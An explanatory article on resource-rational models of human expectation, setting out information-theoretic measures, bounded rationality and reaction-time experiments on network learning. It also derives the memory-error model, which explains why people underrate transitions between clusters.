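# Resource-rational models of human expectation: accuracy against complexity

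## Expectation, surprise and limited minds

Resource-rational models of expectation are mathematical theories of how people predict what comes next. They start from a regular finding in experimental psychology that, even after long exposure to a sequence, people expect some events more, and others less, than the true frequencies warrant. The models treat this gap as a compromise between accuracy and the memory, time and computation that accuracy requires. A mind with limited supplies of each may do best with an internal picture of the world that is somewhat wrong but uses far fewer resources. Other theories predict much the same behaviour without assuming a compromise.

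When a person watches a stream of events, such as syllables in an unfamiliar language or squares lighting up on a screen, several different events could come next. Expecting one of them means giving it a probability, though the person may be unable to state that probability or even notice having one. Experimenters infer it from behaviour. In the usual method, which Lynn and Bassett (2019) describe in *Graph learning*, participants press keys in response to each event, and they respond faster to events they anticipated than to events that surprised them.

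The probability that event j follows event i is a transition probability. Lynn and Bassett illustrate it with an experiment by Saffran and colleagues, who played infants a continuous stream of four nonsense words, each three syllables long. Within a word, each syllable led to the next with probability 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three could begin, so the probability dropped to 1/3. The infants detected this drop, which a learner can use to find word boundaries in speech without pauses.

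A transition network represents each event as a node and links it to the events that can follow it. The matrix A contains the true transition probabilities, where Aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from event i to event j. A second matrix, Â, is a person's internal estimate of A and contains the probabilities they act as if they believed. The models in this field try to explain how Â comes to differ from A.

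### Expectation in bits

The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ q, where q is the probability a person gave it beforehand. Suppose four events can follow the present one, each with probability 0.25. Someone who expects all four equally is surprised by 2 bits whichever one occurs. Someone who gave the event that occurs a probability of only 0.125 is surprised by 3 bits. Each halving of q adds one bit, and an event given a probability of 0 is infinitely surprising.

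Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution p for someone who knows it:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Four equally likely successors have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. If one had a probability of one half and the other three shared the rest equally, the entropy would fall to 1.79 bits. In each case, the entropy is the lowest average surprise an observer can achieve by predicting from the present event alone.

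The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra surprise, on average, that comes from expecting q when p is true:

D(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ (pⱼ / qⱼ)

If a person assigns probability 0.125 to each of the four equally likely successors and the remaining half to events that cannot come next, average surprise is 3 bits. The minimum possible is 2 bits, so the divergence is 1 bit. If the person instead underrates just one successor, at 0.125, and divides the rest equally among the other three, that one event still brings 3 bits of surprise whenever it occurs, but the average is only 2.08 bits. A single bad expectation can therefore add little to average surprise. The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping p and q in the first case makes it infinite, so it matters which distribution a modeller puts first.

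Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable carries about another. Lynn and Bassett discuss a network of fifteen nodes in three clusters of five, where every node has four links. A person who had lost track of the present event would face fifteen equally likely candidates for the next one, an entropy of 3.91 bits. Knowing the present event reduces the entropy to 2 bits. The difference, 1.91 bits, is the mutual information between one event and the next.

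In the same network, a limited mind might gain by being vague. Within each cluster, every pair of nodes is linked except the two outermost, which each link to a neighbouring cluster instead. A person who remembers only which cluster the present event belongs to needs 1.58 bits of memory rather than 3.91, but still has 1.26 of the 1.91 bits available about what comes next. Average surprise rises from 2 bits to 2.65. Whether the memory saved is worth the extra surprise depends on how scarce memory is.

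### The ideal observer

An ideal observer is a perfect procedure for some task, which researchers compare with what people do. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, trace the approach to work on the physical limits of light detection. For a stream of events the procedure can be very simple. Count how often i has led to j, and divide by the number of times i has led to anything:

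Âᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

If an event has occurred 100 times and a particular successor followed it 27 times, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that transition's probability is 0.27, the value that makes the observed sequence most probable. When the true probability is 0.25, the typical error is about 0.04 after 100 occurrences and 0.004 after 10,000. An observer who starts with prior beliefs eventually converges on the same estimate, provided those beliefs rule out nothing that can happen and the network stays fixed.

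The ideal observer also makes errors, but Lynn and Bassett stress that these scatter evenly around the true values and do not depend on the shape of the network. Human errors vary with the network's shape, and in reaction-time experiments people anticipate some links better than others even when every link has the same probability.

The counting rule is simple to state but hard for a person to carry out. The person must recall exactly which event came immediately before, keep a separate tally for each of more than two hundred ordered pairs in a fifteen-node network, and consult the right tallies before the next event arrives. Random slips in either direction would do little lasting harm because they average out. But if the person sometimes misremembers and credits a new event to the one two steps back, the tallies mix one-step and two-step transitions. More experience then makes the person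 surer of an estimate that is converging on the wrong transition matrix.

### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

The idea that a theory of rationality should account for such limits predates these models. Economists had long described a person who knows the available options, can value every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that people carry out the necessary calculations in choices of any complexity, and proposed counting the chooser's own limits among the constraints of the problem. Simon wrote that what theorists call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism", so a limit on computing capacity restricts a chooser just as a limit on running speed does.

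Simon's substitute for maximising, later known as satisficing, is to search until an option reaches an aspiration level and then stop. A homeowner who regards anything above $15,000 as satisfactory accepts the first such offer. Simon tried a method of this kind on two chess positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 of the about 10²⁴ legal variations that a sequence of sixteen moves allows. He allowed that human shortcuts may not be the best available, even among those no more complex than people can handle. Resource rationality later departed from Simon's view on this point.

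In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, John Anderson (1991) set out rational analysis, which derives predictions about thinking from the statistics of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind. The researcher specifies the goal, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour, checks it against data, and then revises. Chater and Oaksford explain that, for memory, Anderson assumed people search stored items one at a time, each at a cost C. The search should stop once pG falls below C, where p is the chance of needing a memory and G is its value if needed. If a useful memory is worth twenty searches, items with less than a 1 in 20 chance of being needed are not worth looking for. Forgetting then looks less like a defect, since a name that appeared one sentence ago is far more likely to matter now than one from last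 week.

Such an argument depends on an accurate description of the environment, and critics complained that theorists could invent whatever environment suited their data. The environment assumed by the memory model has at least some independent support. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words recurred in *New York Times* headlines in a pattern similar to the one the model assumed.

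Anderson had already described performance as expected gain minus a penalty for mental effort, and resource-rational analysis added a new account of the mind's limits. By then, psychologists had gathered dozens of apparent violations of logic and probability theory. Chater (2025) distinguishes several responses to them in *Foundations of Rationality*. Some researchers divide the mind into a fast, error-prone system and a slow, rational one. Others give up formal rationality as a description of thought. Resource rationality belongs with another response, which keeps the rational models but builds severe computational limits into them.

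Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, gave the approach its standard statement. They borrowed from artificial intelligence the notion of bounded optimality, which Lieder (2020) credits to Russell and Subramanian. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Put a brain in place of the machine and a mental procedure h in place of the program, and the best procedure h* for a given situation is

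h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }, over all h that the brain can execute

Here E stands for an expected value and u for the usefulness of the judgement, decision or belief that the procedure produces. The cost is an opportunity cost, the value that the same time and mental resources could have produced elsewhere. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the benefit of further thought levels off but never declines when thinking has no cost. When a steadily growing cost is subtracted, the total benefit peaks and then falls, so there is a best moment to stop.

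Applied to expectation, the thing to choose is the internal estimate, and the trade takes roughly this shape:

minimise β × error(Â) + complexity(Â)

The complexity term penalises a representation for being precise, informative or long to describe, depending on the model. The inverse temperature β sets the weight on accuracy. Â approaches the true matrix A as β grows without limit, and approaches the representation with the smallest penalty as β shrinks towards zero.

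Resource-rational models do not require people to solve an optimisation problem in their heads, which would defeat the purpose of limiting mental effort. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have mostly found the good procedures already, and that people use them. They also relax the standard to what is best given the limited information those processes have had about the world, and they do not expect people to meet even that standard perfectly.

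This approach adds to satisficing a way to derive the stopping point. If the homeowner's offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each further offer costs something, the seller should hold out for a price r at which the expected improvement from one more offer, (20,000 − r)² / 20,000, equals the cost of waiting. If waiting costs $1,250, r is $15,000, the aspiration level in Simon's example. If it costs $200, the seller should refuse anything under $18,000. Lieder and Griffiths cite a general result of this kind by Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information is costly. The aspiration level, which Simon could take as given, thus becomes a prediction that should change with the cost of waiting.

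### Rival accounts and open disputes

Several models of expectation balance accuracy against complexity, but they differ in which mental process they treat as demanding or limited. In the memory-error model, people sometimes attach a new event to the wrong predecessor because recalling the exact order would take more mental resources than it is worth. In models where holding a belief takes mental resources, people depart from the ideal observer's conclusion towards a belief that takes fewer. In channel models, only a limited number of bits about the past can shape an expectation, so people retain the details that predict best.

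Two competing models do not assume a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the first, a learner with a successor representation stores how often each event tends to follow another over many future steps. This is useful for planning and, as a by-product, blurs the next-step probabilities. In the second, a learner with an eligibility trace links each new event to several earlier ones only because its record of them has not yet faded.

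The mechanism is hard to identify from behaviour because these accounts overlap. Lynn and Bassett point out that many models of network learning combine transitions over one, two, three and more steps, with less weight on the longer ones. A good fit to reaction times is therefore evidence that people combine transitions this way, but it does not show whether they do so through faulty recall, foresight or a fading trace.

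Researchers also disagree about which demands on the mind a model should count. Lieder and Griffiths count time and occupied mental resources, while *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes formal accounts that penalize information processing, including the effort of deliberation and any departure from a default policy. Being certain that one particular event comes next may take only a single quick act of recall, so a model that counts time would penalize it little, but a model that rewards high entropy penalizes it more than any other expectation.

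The remaining dispute is whether "optimal under cost" explains or justifies anything. Lieder and Griffiths present their framework as a tool for building models and deny that it is a new standard for judging people, whereas Lieder redefines human rationality as the best possible use of limited resources. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, values optimal models because their failures can reveal limits nobody knew about. The homeowner example shows why sceptics are uneasy. Any asking price between $10,000 and $20,000 is optimal for some cost of waiting, so calling the seller rational tells us little until someone measures that cost independently.

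## What reaction times show about people's expectations

A theory of expectation must explain why people respond faster to some events than to others that are equally likely. Most of the evidence comes from key-pressing experiments known as serial reaction-time tasks. In *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020) showed online participants a row of five grey squares, one for each of five keys: the space bar, H, J, K and L. On each trial, red outlines marked one or two squares, and the participant pressed the matching key or keys. Five single keys and ten pairs gave fifteen possible responses. The next stimulus appeared as soon as the participant responded correctly.

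Each participant responded to 1,500 stimuli, whose order came from a random walk on a transition network. The network had fifteen nodes, and the walk moved from each node to one of four others with equal probability. The instructions covered only which keys to press, so participants were not told that the order followed a pattern. The experimenters matched key combinations to nodes at random for each person so that awkward combinations would not be concentrated in one part of the network.

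Expectation is only one influence on reaction time. Some key combinations take longer than others, and people speed up with practice, especially in the first 500 trials. Lynn and colleagues left out those early trials, along with errors and implausibly short or long times, and kept about 930 trials per person. They used regression to adjust for the key combination, the trial number and the number of trials since the same stimulus had last appeared. The remaining differences were a few hundredths of a second.

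### Three networks with equal probabilities

The modular network that Lynn and Bassett discuss has three clusters of five nodes. Each cluster has three interior nodes and two boundary nodes, which link to neighbouring clusters instead of to each other. Only three of the network's thirty links join different clusters, so the walk crosses between clusters about once in ten steps. From a boundary node, however, the walk is as likely to leave the cluster as it is to move to any given one of the three interior nodes.

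Participants responded 35 ms more slowly to steps between clusters than to steps within them, a difference called the cross-cluster effect. If there were no real difference, the probability of seeing one at least this large by chance (the p-value) would be below 0.001. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Participants' error rate was also about 0.4 percentage points higher on steps between clusters, which suggests they were not slowing down to be more careful.

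Lynn and colleagues also tested a lattice without clusters, a three-by-five grid whose opposite edges join so that every node again has four links. Participants were 23 ms slower in the lattice than in the modular network, averaged over all steps (p < 0.001). The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the cross-cluster effect. It shrinks to 16 ms when the analysis includes the first 500 trials, whereas the cross-cluster effect stays at 35 ms. The estimate also pointed to fewer errors in the lattice, though not significantly (p = 0.18), so some of the slowing there may have been extra care. Lynn and colleagues suggest another reason why errors did not differ significantly. If people make errors mainly on very poorly anticipated steps, the few steps between clusters could add enough errors to the modular network to offset its advantage elsewhere.

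The experimenters used the third network to test how people react to steps that break its rules. Its fifteen nodes form a ring, and each links to the two nearest nodes on either side. After 500 ordinary trials, the experimenters scattered 50 violations, jumps between unlinked nodes, among the remaining 1,000. Twenty were short, between nodes two permitted steps apart, and thirty were long, between nodes three or four permitted steps apart. The 78 participants reacted 38 ms more slowly to short violations than to permitted steps, and 63 ms more slowly to long ones. In a direct comparison, reactions to long violations were 28 ms slower than reactions to short ones (p = 0.011). People had not seen either kind of jump during the first 500 trials, yet the longer ones seem to have surprised them more.

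### What counting explains

A learner who counts transitions accurately should show none of these differences. Counting errors scatter evenly around 0.25 whatever the shape of the network, so they cancel when averaged over many links and people. A step between clusters should then be no more surprising than one within a cluster, and the lattice no more surprising than the modular network. In the ring, the count for every violation starts at zero. A cautious learner might reserve a little probability for transitions that have never occurred, but counting gives no reason to reserve more for short jumps than for long ones.

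People do still learn the frequencies that counting measures. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) gave each of 177 people a different random network in which some nodes had more links than others. If a node has k links and the walk follows each with equal probability, the next step carries log₂ k bits of surprise for someone who knows the network, which is 1 bit for a node with two links and 3 bits for a node with eight. Average reaction times rose almost linearly, by 32 ms for each additional bit (correlation 0.99).

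The line is so straight partly because each point averages many responses. A regression on individual trials gave a somewhat smaller slope of 26 ms per bit. Lynn and colleagues also compared reaction times with the number of links node by node, keeping each person's data separate, and found a correlation of only 0.23. Responses were slightly faster to nodes that themselves had many links (correlation −0.10). Accurate counting does not obviously predict this, but extra practice could explain it, because a random walk visits well-connected nodes more often.

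At a slope of 32 ms per bit, the 35 ms cross-cluster delay corresponds to about one extra bit of surprise, as if people thought a step between clusters was about half as likely as a step within one. This is only a rough guide, because the slope comes from different networks and is based on surprise calculated from the true probabilities rather than from people's own expectations.

Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared reaction times for different kinds of steps in the modular network. Steps between clusters were 39 ms slower than steps between two interior nodes, and 31 ms slower than steps between an interior and a boundary node. Within a cluster, steps that involved a boundary node were 7 ms slower than those between interior nodes. Error rates followed the same order. The 7 ms difference was highly significant in their regression, but the regression assumed that the effect was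 the same size in everyone, and a further analysis in the paper found that the effects varied significantly from person to person. The uncertainty about the 7 ms difference is therefore probably larger than the regression estimated.

In another experiment, 84 people responded to both the modular network and a random network in which every node had four links. They were 24 ms faster in the modular network (p < 0.001). The random networks varied from person to person, so this result makes it less likely that the modular-lattice effect comes from a peculiarity of the lattice. The difference in errors was again not significant (p = 0.33).

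### The problem of recent stimuli

People respond faster to something they have just seen, whether or not they expected it. A random walk tends to stay in one cluster for a while, so a stimulus from that cluster has often appeared within the last few trials, but the first stimulus from the next cluster usually has not. This difference in recency could slow people down at cluster boundaries even if they had learned nothing about the network. In the main regression, each additional trial since a stimulus last appeared added 1.4 ms to the reaction time, so 25 more trials would add 35 ms.

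The regression removes the recency effect only if it estimates the effect correctly at every delay. It treats each additional trial since a stimulus last appeared as adding 1.4 ms to the reaction time, whether two trials have passed or forty. If the benefit of repetition fades quickly at first and slowly later, the adjustment will be wrong at some delays and leave some of the recency effect behind. Lynn and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons on trials matched for recency. They compared stimuli that had last appeared the same number of trials ago, or within the same range, and separately compared stimuli that had appeared equally often in the last ten trials.

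| Comparison | Main estimate | Matched on time since last appearance | Matched on appearances in last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between clusters, against within | 35 ms slower | Significant at every delay tested except eight trials | Significant except for stimuli that had appeared twice |
| Lattice, against modular network | 23 ms slower | Not significant at three, nine, or ten or more trials | Significant in two of four groups |
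| Long violations, against short | 28 ms slower | Significant in two of seven ranges | Not significant in any group |

The cross-cluster effect holds up well. The modular-lattice effect fails when a stimulus has been absent for ten or more trials, which is a problem because recency should matter least there. The paper's main text describes both effects as remaining significant, which overstates the evidence for the second. Lynn and colleagues call their evidence on long and short violations tentative. With only 50 violations per person, spread over several ranges, these tests could easily miss a real difference.

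A second experiment tried to control recency by changing the sequence. A Hamiltonian walk follows the links of a network but visits every node exactly once, so no stimulus can repeat within it. Each of 120 people first saw 700 steps of an ordinary random walk on the modular network, then eight rounds, each with 85 random steps followed by a Hamiltonian walk of 15. During the Hamiltonian walks, people were still 36 ms slower on steps between clusters than on steps within them (p = 0.010).

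This control was incomplete because each Hamiltonian walk followed a stretch of random steps, so people had usually just seen several stimuli from the cluster in which it began. When Lynn and colleagues kept only the trials after the first crossing in each Hamiltonian walk, the effect fell to 28 ms and was barely significant (p = 0.043). It also weakened as people saw more Hamiltonian walks. A learned expectation should weaken in this way, because Hamiltonian walks have different transition probabilities from random walks. When a Hamiltonian walk reaches a boundary node whose neighbour in the next cluster is still unvisited, it may be certain to cross.

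In another experiment, whether people slowed down on entering a new cluster depended on the type of walk they saw. Karuza, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Process reveals structure*, had about 60 people judge whether abstract images were rotated, while the images followed a walk on the same modular network. One group saw a random walk, another saw walks that used every link once, and a third saw Hamiltonian walks, which visit every node once. The first two groups slowed down, but the Hamiltonian group showed no significant slowdown (p = 0.236). The difference between the random and Hamiltonian groups remained after the researchers adjusted for recency (p = 0.014).

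This differs from the Hamiltonian result of Lynn and colleagues, perhaps because their participants had already learned the network from 700 random steps. The Hamiltonian group in the study by Karuza and colleagues had no such training. Their sequences seldom repeated the links of one cluster in quick succession, and each image became easier to predict as fewer unvisited images remained. People may need repeated exposure to a cluster before its boundaries slow them down.

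An older result is harder to reconcile with an effect of clusters beyond recency. Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, studied how people divide a continuous sequence into events when its transition probabilities are uniform. According to Karuza and colleagues, the supplementary reaction times in that paper came from people who first saw 35 minutes of random walk, then alternating random and Hamiltonian walks. Lynn and colleagues later used a very similar design, but in the earlier study responses slowed at cluster boundaries only in the random walks. Schapiro and colleagues attributed the slowing to recent repetition. The reaction-time evidence for a cluster effect beyond recency therefore comes mainly from the matched trials, with some support from the Hamiltonian walks of Lynn and colleagues.

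People's sensitivity to clusters also appears in measures other than reaction times. When participants in the 2013 study marked where they felt one event ended and another began, they tended to choose the boundaries between clusters. They did this about as well in Hamiltonian walks as in random ones. The study also found traces of the clusters in brain activity.

### Heard and unheard transitions

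If people hold a distorted picture of the network, some transitions that never occurred should feel familiar to them, and some that did occur should feel unfamiliar. Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023), in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network structure*, tested this with 727 French adults. Participants listened to a stream made up of twelve tones or twelve syllables, played at about four sounds a second. The sounds formed two clusters of six, and every permitted transition from a sound was equally likely.

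The researchers used three versions of the network. In the full version, as in the modular network, every pair of sounds within a cluster was linked except the two boundary sounds. The sparse version left out one possible link for each sound, and the high-sparse version left out two. As a result, some transitions fitted the clusters but never occurred in the stream.

After 4.4 minutes of listening, participants pressed a key whenever they noticed a change in the group of sounds. They then heard pairs of four-sound sequences and chose the one that fitted the stream better. One sequence in each pair contained only transitions they had heard within a cluster. The other sequence had a middle transition that was either heard between clusters, unheard within a cluster or unheard between clusters. If people chose this other sequence less than half the time, they found its middle transition less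 familiar than the heard transitions within a cluster. Participants then repeated both tasks, and the main results come from this second session.

Someone who counted transitions accurately would accept all the ones they had heard and no others. In the sparse network, people chose unheard transitions within a cluster about as often as heard ones, and rejected heard transitions between clusters (p < 0.01). Benjamin and colleagues call these tendencies completion and pruning, respectively. Unheard transitions within clusters also scored higher for familiarity than heard transitions between clusters (p < 0.05). These results are evidence against accurate counting, but several different learning models reproduce both tendencies, so they don't show which process people use instead.

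Completion has somewhat broader support than pruning. In the high-sparse network, people also chose unheard transitions within a cluster at about chance level, which suggests that they noticed nothing new. But a result at chance cannot prove that two kinds of transition sounded equally familiar, and each person judged only four such cases per session. People significantly rejected heard transitions between clusters only in the sparse network, even though the full network's clusters were the most tightly connected. In the high-sparse network, the advantage of unheard transitions within clusters over those between clusters was marginal (p = 0.046 before correction for multiple tests). The only transitions that people rejected in all three networks were unheard ones between clusters, which are both new and out of place.

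The key presses showed the same sensitivity to clusters. People pressed more often after a step between clusters in all three networks, though the effect was small in the high-sparse one. Benjamin and colleagues warn that habituation might explain this, because listeners may tire of the sounds in one cluster and notice the change when new ones arrive. They could not use Hamiltonian walks to check, because the high-sparse network allows only one such walk from any starting sound. The choices between short sequences avoid this problem, but the effect took longer to appear there for speech. In the first session, people who had heard syllables chose almost at random, perhaps because their knowledge of French competed with the artificial sequence. By the second session, their choices no longer differed detectably from those of people who had heard tones.

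## Memory errors as a balance of accuracy and entropy

Participants in the reaction-time experiments became sensitive to clusters that no single transition probability reveals. Lynn and colleagues propose that this happens because people sometimes misremember what came before. In their memory-error model, people only try to count which event follows which, and their errors make them sensitive to the clusters. This is a simpler explanation than an elaborate mental procedure that looks for structure on several scales at once.

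### Counting with slips

Each time an event arrives, a person with accurate memory recalls the previous event and adds one to the count for that pair. In the memory-error model, the person recalls the event Δt steps before the correct one with probability P(Δt). Recall is correct when Δt = 0, and when Δt = 1 the person recalls the event just before the correct one.

Suppose that K, L and M have occurred in that order and N now arrives. An accurate counter gives the whole point to the transition from M to N. A person who recalls the right event half the time, and the one before it a quarter of the time, gives half a point to M→N, a quarter to L→N and the rest to transitions from earlier events. In general, when event j arrives, the tally ñᵢⱼ grows by the probability that the person recalls i as the previous event:

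Bₜ(i) = Σ P(Δt), over every lag Δt at which the event was i

The person then divides the tallies just as an accurate counter would. The equations split each point into fractions, but someone who recalled a single event each time and gave it the full point would reach the same estimates in the long run.

### The balance that sets the slips

This counting rule works with any memory distribution P(Δt). To derive a specific one, Lynn and colleagues assume that the brain keeps both error and computational complexity as low as it can. They measure error by the average lag, E = Σ P(Δt)Δt, so recalling an event three steps too early counts as three times the error of recalling an event one step too early.

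They require that complexity increase as recall becomes more certain, and that the complexity of two independent memories equal the sum of their separate complexities. Citing a proof by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, they conclude that complexity must be negative entropy, −S, where S = −Σ P(Δt) ln P(Δt). Perfect recall puts all the probability on one lag, so it has zero entropy and the highest complexity. Spreading the probability over more lags lowers the complexity. Both measures are debatable, but the rest of the model follows from them.

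The quantity to minimise is the free energy:

F = βE − S

The inverse temperature β is the price of one step of lag, in units of entropy. (With natural logarithms, one unit is 1.44 bits.) To find the minimum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one lag to the next. For each unit of probability moved, the error term rises by β and the entropy rises by ln[P(Δt)/P(Δt+1)]. At the minimum no such move can help, so the two must be equal. Each further step back is therefore less likely than the last by the same factor, e^(−β), which is the discount factor η. This gives

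P(Δt) = e^(−βΔt) / Z = (1 − η)η^Δt

where Z = 1/(1 − η) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution.

When β is 0.30, η is 0.741. The person recalls the right event 26% of the time, the one before it 19% of the time and the one before that 14% of the time. The average lag is 2.9 steps, and the free energy is −1.35, compared with 0 for perfect recall. A person equally likely to recall any of the last seven events would have a similar average lag of 3 steps but lower entropy, so the free energy would be higher, at −1.05.

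### From slips to a distorted network

After a long walk, the tallies depend only on the network and the memory distribution. Someone who slips by one step credits a two-step transition as if it were a single step, and someone who slips by two steps credits a three-step transition. The matrix A² contains the probabilities of getting from one event to another in two steps, A³ the probabilities for three steps, and so on. The internal estimate is therefore a weighted average of these matrices:

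Â = Σ P(Δt) A^(Δt+1) = (1 − η)(A + ηA² + η²A³ + …)

The frequency of the starting event drops out, because a common event collects more points for all its transitions and the division cancels this. Adding up the series gives

Â = (1 − η)A(I − ηA)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. Apart from the factor 1 − η, the same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where it describes forecasts rather than memory slips.

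The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as Â = (1 − η)A + ηAÂ. The expectation that j will follow i combines the true probability, with weight 1 − η, and the average expectation of j after i's possible successors, with weight η. A person thus expects j after i partly because j tends to follow the events that follow i.

As β grows without limit, η goes to 0, slips disappear and Â becomes the true matrix A. As β shrinks towards 0, the person becomes equally likely to recall any past event, so each row of Â approaches the overall frequencies of the events. In the modular network of fifteen nodes, every event then has an expected probability of 1/15 whatever came before, and average surprise rises to 3.91 bits. The clusters have no effect on expectations at this extreme, or under perfect recall, where every link has probability 0.25.

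### The modular network at β = 0.30

Lynn and colleagues fitted β to each participant's reaction times. The fitted β averaged 0.30 over the sequences whose best-fitting value was neither zero nor infinite. At β = 0.30, correct recall contributes 0.065 to the expected probability of each link in the modular network, or 26% of the true probability of 0.25.

One-step slips start to separate the links. Two interior nodes of a cluster have three neighbours in common, so the probability of getting from one to the other in two steps is 3/16. An interior node and a boundary node have two neighbours in common, so the probability is 2/16. Two boundary nodes joined across clusters have none, so the probability is zero. One-step slips have a weight of 0.19, so they add 0.036, 0.024 and nothing to the three kinds of link. Longer slips add further amounts, and the totals are:

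| Transition | True probability | Expected probability | Surprise when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two interior nodes | 0.25 | 0.183 | 2.45 bits |
| Between an interior and a boundary node | 0.25 | 0.163 | 2.61 bits |
| Between clusters | 0.25 | 0.106 | 3.23 bits |
| Between the two boundary nodes of one cluster | 0 | 0.095 | Never occurs |

On average, the expected probability of a link within a cluster is 0.170, about 1.6 times that of a link between clusters. This difference would explain why people respond more slowly when the sequence enters a new cluster. The ratio is close to its maximum, which the model reaches when β is around 0.2. The memory errors raise average surprise from 2 bits to about 2.63 bits per event.

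The last row of the table resembles the completion and pruning that Benjamin and colleagues found, in which listeners accepted unheard transitions within a cluster but rejected real ones between clusters. A person with a β of 0.30 expects the impossible step between two boundary nodes almost as strongly as a real step between clusters. If β is below about 0.22, the person expects the impossible step more strongly. The same memory errors therefore produce both completion and pruning.

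Some expectation also goes to events that cannot come next. After an interior node, the four possible successors receive only 0.69 of the probability. About 0.13 goes to an immediate repeat of the same stimulus, which the network does not allow, and the remaining 0.18 goes to other clusters.

### Predictions for the other networks

A stronger test is whether the same β accounts for results from networks of a different shape. The average expected probability of a link is 0.119 in the lattice and 0.164 in the modular network. Linked nodes share fewer neighbours in the lattice, so memory errors more often pair nodes that never follow each other. In the ring, the averages are 0.140 for permitted steps, 0.055 for short violations and 0.020 for long ones. Under the model, long violations should therefore be more surprising than short ones, even though neither has happened before.

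To turn these expectations into reaction times, Lynn and colleagues assume that people respond faster in direct proportion to the expected probability. The cross-cluster effect can then set the scale. A difference of 6.4 percentage points in expectation corresponds to a delay of 35 ms, or about 5.5 ms per point. With β fixed at 0.30, this scale gives rough predictions for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in expected probability | Predicted delay | Observed delay |
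|---|---|---|---|
| Between clusters, against within | 6.4 points | 35 ms (sets the scale) | 35 ms |
| Lattice, against modular network | 4.5 points | 25 ms | 23 ms |
| Short violations, against permitted steps | 8.5 points | 47 ms | 38 ms |
| Long violations, against permitted steps | 12.0 points | 66 ms | 63 ms |

This is a good match for a model with one memory parameter and one scale, and it is the best reason to take the model seriously, since accurate counting cannot explain the pattern. But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same β and has seen an unlimited number of events. It also depends on how expectation affects speed. If reaction times rise in proportion to surprise in bits, as Lynn and colleagues assume in their work on information processing, the same calculation predicts a delay of about 71 ms for short violations, nearly twice the observed delay.

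Extra practice could explain why people respond slightly faster to well-connected nodes, but in the model, memory slips could also contribute. They shift every expectation towards the overall frequency of each event, which is higher for those nodes.

### Why forgetting does not reveal clusters

Many kinds of bad memory would not produce these effects. Suppose a person recalls the order of events perfectly but later loses half of the recorded transitions at random. If they had recorded 100 transitions from one event, 50 remain. The typical error in estimating a transition probability of 0.25 rises from 0.043 to 0.061, but the estimates still scatter evenly around 0.25. Lynn and colleagues conclude that such forgetting only adds noise, which cannot make steps between clusters seem less likely than steps within them.

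Mixing up the order of events has a different effect because these mistakes depend on the network's structure. The walk usually stays in one cluster for several steps, so an event recalled by mistake usually comes from the same cluster as the right one. Associating an event with the wrong predecessor therefore tends to strengthen links within the cluster.

The distinction depends on what the person forgets. Forgetting a complete record that M led to N only shrinks the sample. But if someone has forgotten M by the time N arrives, and links N to the latest event they still remember, they make the kind of error that the model describes. If each event has an independent 74% chance of being forgotten, the latest remembered event is the right one 26% of the time and the one before it 19% of the time, as in the Boltzmann distribution at β = 0.30. Simple forgetting can therefore reveal clusters if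 people link the events on either side of a gap.

### Language, music and other communication networks

If people learn in this way, some networks will suit them better than others. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, Lynn and colleagues asked whether the networks people use to communicate are among these. They examined about 40 networks, including the order of nouns in literary texts, notes in pieces of music, links between web pages, citations between scientific papers and friendships on Facebook. In a noun network, two nouns are linked if one follows the other somewhere in the text, ignoring the words in between.

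The researchers calculated the entropy and KL divergence of a random walk on each network. The KL divergence here is the extra surprise for an observer whose expectations follow the memory-error formula. For this observer they set η to 0.80, the average across their experimental participants, which means the observer recalls the right event 20% of the time. They then compared each network with 100 random networks that had the same numbers of nodes and links.

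The divergence, which is the average number of bits that memory errors add, is at most −log₂(1 − η), because correct recall alone gives each real successor at least a fraction 1 − η of its true probability. At η = 0.80 this limit is 2.32 bits. A very large random network comes close to the limit because errors there almost never match a real link.

Almost every real network in the sample had higher entropy and lower divergence than its randomised versions. These examples are in bits:

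| Network | Entropy, real | Entropy, randomised | Divergence, real | Divergence, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns in Shakespeare | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.74 | 2.17 |
| Nouns in William Blake | 2.59 | 2.24 | 1.64 | 1.77 |
| Edinburgh Thesaurus | 6.26 | 5.88 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| Facebook friendships | 4.22 | 3.59 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Web pages in the "Indochina" sample | 3.88 | 3.33 | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| Notes in the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" | 3.62 | 3.42 | 0.49 | 1.21 |

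A network with low divergence can still be hard to predict. The imagined observer's average surprise is 7.89 bits for Shakespeare's nouns and 6.33 bits for the randomised network. But the observer's errors account for only 22% of the surprise for Shakespeare's nouns, compared with 34% for the randomised network. Lynn and colleagues call this efficient communication because the sequence carries a lot of information and the observer's errors add relatively little to the surprise.

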